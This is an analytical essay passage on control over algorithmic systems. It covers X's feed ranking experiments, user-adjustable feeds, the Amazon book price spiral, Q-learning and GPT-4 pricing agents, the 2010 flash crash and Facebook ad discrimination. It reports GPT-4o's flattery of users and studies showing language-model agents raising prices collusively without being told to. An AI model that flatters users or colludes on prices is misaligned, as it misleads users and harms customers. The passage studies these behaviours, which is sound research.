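X let its users choose between the ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. About a quarter of the 4,965 participants were using the chronological feed when they joined the study. Randomly assigning participants to a feed therefore produced two experiments, one on turning the ranking on and one on turning it off. The researchers paid people to stay on their assigned feed. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with staying on the same one.

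| | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the figures in the second column differs significantly from zero. If turning the ranking off undid the effect of turning it on, they would be about as far below zero as the figures in the first column are above it. Three times as many people took part in the second experiment as in the first, so a lack of data is not the reason.

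Gauthier and colleagues trace much of this to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists, and fewer from news organisations. Some people who had just switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these people would still see the activists' posts after switching back.

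The researchers checked this by collecting the chronological feed that each person would have seen at the end. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the collected feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with ranking than for those who had not. The ranking itself raised the share by only 2.9 points. At most 599 people supplied the collected feeds, and the true difference between the two groups could be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but the effect of ranking on whom people follow may well be larger than its effect on the order of posts.

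This evidence has an important gap because the researchers compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began, rather than turning the ranking on and then off again for the same people. People who go to the trouble of choosing a chronological feed may react differently. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the difference.

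Given this finding, the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram may show only that removing the ranking comes too late to change the political attitudes of people who have used it for years. Many people took the result to mean that ranking does not affect those attitudes.

X could go further and remove from users' follow lists the accounts they began to follow because of its ranking. But users chose to follow those accounts, and many would be annoyed to lose them. Designers would have to decide which of these choices were really the users' own, and they can't do that by changing a setting.

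### Corrections by users and governments

Users can sometimes correct a feed without waiting for the firm. MySky, a feed that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built for the social network Bluesky, lets people set the weights themselves. It has more than 60,000 daily users, according to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026).

Its settings follow the stages of an ordinary ranking system. Users first decide how much of the feed comes from people they follow, posts those people liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. Users then set how much weight to give engaging posts and constructive posts, and how heavily to penalise repeated authors and topics.

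If MySky scored the helpful post A at 0.20 for engagement and 0.80 for being constructive, and the provoking post B at 0.54 for engagement and 0.10 for being constructive, A would rank first with equal weights, by 0.50 to 0.32. Only a user who put more than about two thirds of the weight on engagement would see B first.

Most platforms offer much cruder controls, which *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* describes as blunt on/off switches, such as a button that clears the viewing history. The study's 19 participants tried a mock-up that included a diary of how their searches, skips and new follows had changed what the system recommended. A tool like that might have shown X's users that their feeds were moving to the right, and why.

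But a user who corrects her own feed doesn't change anyone else's, and authors will keep writing for the majority. DiResta and Kramer themselves stress the power of default settings. In the X experiment, three quarters of participants were using the default feed when they joined.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Australia's government is going ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in. Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without ranking but use the apps less when they get them. Hutchinson replies that less scrolling might be good for people, even if it is bad for the companies.

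The experiments give the plan mixed support. Judging by the 2020 results, Australians would spend less time on Facebook and see fewer insults but more untrustworthy content. People who have used ranked feeds for years would still follow the accounts they found through them. The change may help newcomers most, since they would choose accounts without ranking, but no experiment has yet followed such people.

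### Failing to notice, failing to repair and declining to repair

| Case | Time to notice | Time to change | Share removed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Three days from the start of release, though testers had doubts earlier | Hours for the first repair, about a day more for the rest | Presumably all that the update had added | Earlier flattery, and whatever users did on bad advice |
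| YouTube, 2019 | Unknown | A little over four months to the low point | 70% of watch time, by YouTube's count | Recommendations only 40% below the starting level by February 2020 |
| Facebook's emergency measures, 2020 | Unknown | In effect from about election day | About 24% of the untrustworthy share | The share rose again by March 2021 |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Set by researchers | At once | None for untrustworthy content, which increased | Attitudes as before |
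| Hostile posts on X, 2024 | Set by researchers | At once | 91% of exposure | Unknown after the first day |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 2024–25 | Set by researchers | At once | Unknown, since the level without ranking is unknown | Most of the polarisation, and slightly worse experiences |
| Turning off X's ranking, 2023 | Set by researchers | At once | None detected for attitudes | Accounts that people already followed |
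| MySky, 2026 | Up to each user | At once | Not measured | Other people's feeds |
| Australia's plan, 2026 | Unknown | Not yet complete | Not yet known | Probably the accounts that existing users follow |

The problem with GPT-4o was mainly that OpenAI failed to notice its flattery, as the opacity view predicts. The critics' view also applies in part, because OpenAI knew that flattery was a risk and had no test for it.

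X could have turned off its ranking at any moment, but this would not have reversed the change in attitudes. This failure of ability weakens a common reply to the loss-of-control view, which is that a firm can always switch its ranking off. The reply assumes that the effects will stop when the software does. Turning off the ranking was only the most obvious repair, though, and others might work.

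Facebook's withdrawal of its emergency measures looks like a refusal to act, especially if the employees are right about the motive. This supports the third view, as does the company's limited use of its reshare repair earlier that year. Firms may also say they can't act when they are unwilling to. DiResta and Kramer note that Meta said for years that making its apps much safer would break them, yet it agreed to new protections for teenagers once nearly all the states had taken it to court.

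The hostile posts on X are harder to classify. Outsiders with a browser extension removed most of them with little or no drop in the time users spent on the platform, and X already has a language model that can label posts. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for why X leaves them in place. But to call it a refusal, a critic would have to show that someone with the power to change the feed had considered such a fix and rejected it.

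One kind of failure can also turn into another. Suppose that each week the two-post feed leads 1% of the viewers who don't yet follow a provocative author to start following him. If the team notices after three weeks, about 3% of viewers follow him. If it notices after a year, about 41% do. The team can lower the reply weight in a few hours in either case, but after a year that 41% will keep seeing his posts because they follow him.

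## Who is in control when several algorithms interact?

A firm that wants to correct its own feed can at least change the software that causes the problem. When several firms' programs react to one another, each firm controls only its own program, and perhaps nobody controls the combined result. The clearest examples come from markets, where programs respond to each other's prices.

### The $23 million book about flies

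In spring 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices of the two new copies and explained them in a blog post, which the AI Incident Database preserves as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

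Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds, a price that started at p is p × 1.2684ⁿ, which grows without limit and doubles about every three days. This fits Eisen's record, in which bordeebook's price rose from about $2.198 million on the first day to a peak of $23.70 million ten rounds later, on 18 April.

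If the product of the two multipliers is below 1, prices fall. Had bordeebook added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have dropped slowly towards zero. Prices stay steady only if the product is exactly 1, because neither rule depends on what the book cost or what anyone would pay for it. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase.

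Each rule made some sense for the seller that used it. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than bordeebook. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller who set prices by hand.

Opacity explains very little here. Each rule is a single multiplication, and an outsider worked both out in days just by reloading a web page. The sellers evidently weren't checking the prices. They could still act, since on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. One seller's correction fixed both prices because the rule that had raised them also applied when a price fell.

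### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Nobody gained from the book spiral, but high prices are more worrying when customers will still pay them, and programs can learn to charge such prices without being instructed to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

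A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. After each move, the program updates one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight later profit gets. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. In each round, two programs each chose one of 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices they had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices in each of 225 situations, each program's table had 3,375 cells. The programs chose at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in their tables. They could communicate only through prices.

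Each unit cost 1 to supply, and customers could buy from either firm or not at all. Firm 1's sales were

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. This formula gives the following profits per period.

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.47, the competitive price | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both at 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
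| Firm 1 cuts to 1.62, firm 2 stays at 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.236 |
| Both at 1.54 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Both at 1.92, the price a monopolist would set | 0.337 | 0.337 |

At the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium, neither firm could gain by changing its own price if they met only once. At a price of 1.78, each firm has an incentive to undercut the other, yet many pairs of programs settled near that price. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, the programs' profits were between 0.7 and 0.9 across all the settings tried. The average was 0.85 in the main experiment, and it fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

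To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program typically responded by cutting its price from 1.78 to about 1.54. The first program cut its price too, and both prices returned to their earlier level over the next five to seven periods. By the table's figures, undercutting gains 0.032 in the current period and loses 0.073 in the next period alone. Undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

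This looks like a cartel that punishes cheating, which is what many economists mean by collusion. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave less weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 0.16, as one would expect if the prospect of later losses had kept prices high.

### Does anyone get punished?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and found the same high prices and the same dip and recovery after a forced cut. They then forced one program to raise its price, which should benefit a cartel partner. In 960 pairs, the other program cut its own price, much as it had after the forced cut. In nine pairs out of ten, prices eventually returned to the same place from every possible combination, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

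They also calculated each program's most profitable departure from its usual strategy, whereas the earlier test tried only a one-period price cut. The best departure raised profit by 17.5% on average. On this evidence, the programs keep prices high because they never learn that departing from their usual strategy would be more profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute the earlier finding that in about half the pairs, both programs responded optimally at the prices they actually reached, so the size of the missed profit may depend on how one measures it.

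Their last test matters most for the question of control. They switched off learning and matched programs from different pairs. The rise in prices above the competitive level shrank by 80%. Neither program in a pair tended to charge high prices on its own, so an auditor who examined one alone, or against a new opponent, could have judged it harmless.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can arise with no threat of punishment, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests that look for punishment can miss such prices. It also cites a finding that programs price competitively if they update their estimates for all prices, not just the ones they charged. A designer's technical choice can therefore determine what customers pay, even if the designer never thought about rivals.

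It is also unclear whether any of this happens outside simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and reports that the collusion disappears if the programs keep experimenting enough. The programs also learn slowly. With middling settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) weakens the objection about speed, because more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in the same market, though only in some runs.

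### Petrol stations and language models

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, the researchers relied on adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters.

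In an early version of the study, circulated in 2020, Assad and the other researchers estimated the rise in margins at 9% and found it only where a station had local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. Software that merely found better prices should also have helped stations with no rivals, so the pattern suggests that the effect comes from programs reacting to each other. It doesn't show whether the programs learned anything, since two copies of a fixed rule might also weaken competition.

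Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They told each agent in plain language to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that it cooperate or retaliate. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level.

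The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and another mentioned that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the two firms close to monopoly profits. Few managers would guess that such an instruction could make their customers pay more.

Fish and colleagues also looked for a cause in the notes each agent wrote to itself. Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. When the researchers rewound a run and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. This shows that worry about price wars can raise prices, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, since it appears in so few of the notes. A later version of the paper, from August 2026, found that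 the main results hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

Prices also depend on more than the agents' instructions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that read the raw record of past prices and chose a new price each period could keep prices high. When both agents instead got a summary and only occasionally revised a set of probabilities for different prices, prices moved towards the competitive level. In some mixed pairs, one agent kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Because the result depended on how each firm had connected its model to the market and on what its rival had done, Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the prompts and models is not enough.

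The firms in these experiments have not obviously lost control, since they wanted profit and got it. Customers and competition authorities dislike the result. But no firm could have produced the high prices alone, and a manager who reads every instruction given to the firm's own agent may still not know why they occurred.

US law has had trouble with such cases. *Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion in the legal sense requires an agreement, so high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful. Prosecutors are less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad's position is close to Kroll's argument about inscrutability. It fits a firm that has noticed the high prices and kept the software, but it is harder to apply to a firm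 whose program would price competitively against any other competitor.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Interacting programs can also do damage too quickly for managers to discuss it. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Staff of the two responsible regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch published an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

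Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The investor used a program set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, which was partly manual and took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

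The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, at first bought many of the contracts, then began selling, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that much trading called for more than 2,400 further sales. So the selling program sold faster as volume rose, although real demand had almost vanished. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

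At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some sellers held back and buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to climb. The selling program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. It evidently could not cause a crash by itself, and the danger came from its combination with the other programs and a nervous market.

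Individual shares then had their own crisis, and here automatic pauses made things worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Pausing made sense for each firm, but when many withdrew at once, almost nobody was left to trade with. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

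The exchange's pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas a firm's own pause removed one participant and left the others trading. Regulators quickly applied this lesson, and in June the SEC approved rules requiring all US exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

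Opacity contributed to the crash, since trading firms paused partly because they could not tell whether the prices were real. But even a trader who knew every program in the market would have had only minutes to persuade the others to change theirs. The crash is closer than any feed to Wiener's example of a driver who reacts after the car has hit the wall.

### Job adverts that reached mostly men

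Advertisers on Facebook choose a target audience, and the platform selects which people in that audience see the advert. To measure the effect of this selection, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on adverts, requesting the same audience each time. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

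Part of the cause was competition between advertisers. Facebook auctions each advertising space. Suppose other advertisers will pay up to 3 cents to reach a woman and 2 cents to reach a man. An advertiser whose budget allows bids of 2.5 cents will reach only men, although it wanted to reach both and nobody meant to exclude women. In the real tests, the same advert went to over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one.

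Facebook's own predictions of who would find an advert relevant had a larger effect. To show that the predictions were automatic, Ali and colleagues made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the adverts differently depending on whether the hidden picture showed something stereotypically male or female. Viewers could not have reacted to the picture, so software must have classified it.

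Advertisers had little chance of noticing the whole problem, since Facebook did not report the race of the people their adverts reached. Unlike the two booksellers, they were all using a system that one company owned and could change. After the US government sued, Meta agreed in June 2022 to change the system for housing adverts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta's new system compares the people eligible to see an advert with those who actually see it, and reduces the difference. The agreement set targets for most housing adverts. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of these adverts, and at most 10% by estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0%. An outside reviewer checked the figures, and a court was to oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026.

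In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in the settlement's target. It counts how often Meta shows an advert, not how many people see it. If 50 men see an advert for a flat once each and ten women see it five times each, the count is even, but five times as many men have heard about the flat. Meta could therefore meet the target without giving many more women the chance to apply.

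### Control that nobody had to lose

Nobody ever controlled the joint price of the fly book, so "loss of control" is a misleading description of what happened. The same is true of most prices that people set by hand. Economists usually count this lack of control in a market's favour, because a seller who could dictate the price would raise it. It becomes a problem only when the result leaves the range that competition or ordinary caution would have kept it in and nobody can bring it back.

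On this reading, Barrett and colleagues' test of whether a system has gone outside its safe limits suits interacting programs better than looking for the person who lost control. It also explains why the drift described in *Gradual Disempowerment* could be serious even if every firm's software followed its owner's instructions. The opacity view is still useful, but the programs' combined behaviour needs to be visible, and publishing each program separately would not reveal it. The view that firms chose the result is strongest for Meta, since it owned both the auction and the predictions. A company with that much power over a joint result has a control gap if it ignores serious harm. The view is weakest for the traders of 2010, although the large investor did choose a program that took no account of price.

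A circuit breaker can provide some of the missing control, even if its operator doesn't understand any of the programs. If Amazon had held back any listing whose price rose by more than 50% in a week, the fly book would have triggered the rule after two rounds, which raised its price by about 61% (1.2684² ≈ 1.61). Only Amazon could have applied such a limit to both sellers.

But a breaker can stop prices but can't set them at the right level, and it responds only to sudden change. Two programs that settle at a price of 1.78 would never trip one. To see that anything was wrong, a regulator would have to know that the competitive price was 1.47, which is easy in a simulation and very hard in a real market.

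A regulator might instead try to separate programs that have adapted to each other, for example by making firms replace their pricing software from time to time. When Calvano and colleagues matched their programs with ones they had not trained with and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. That recovery would take more than a year if prices change once an hour, but could take less than a day if they change every second.
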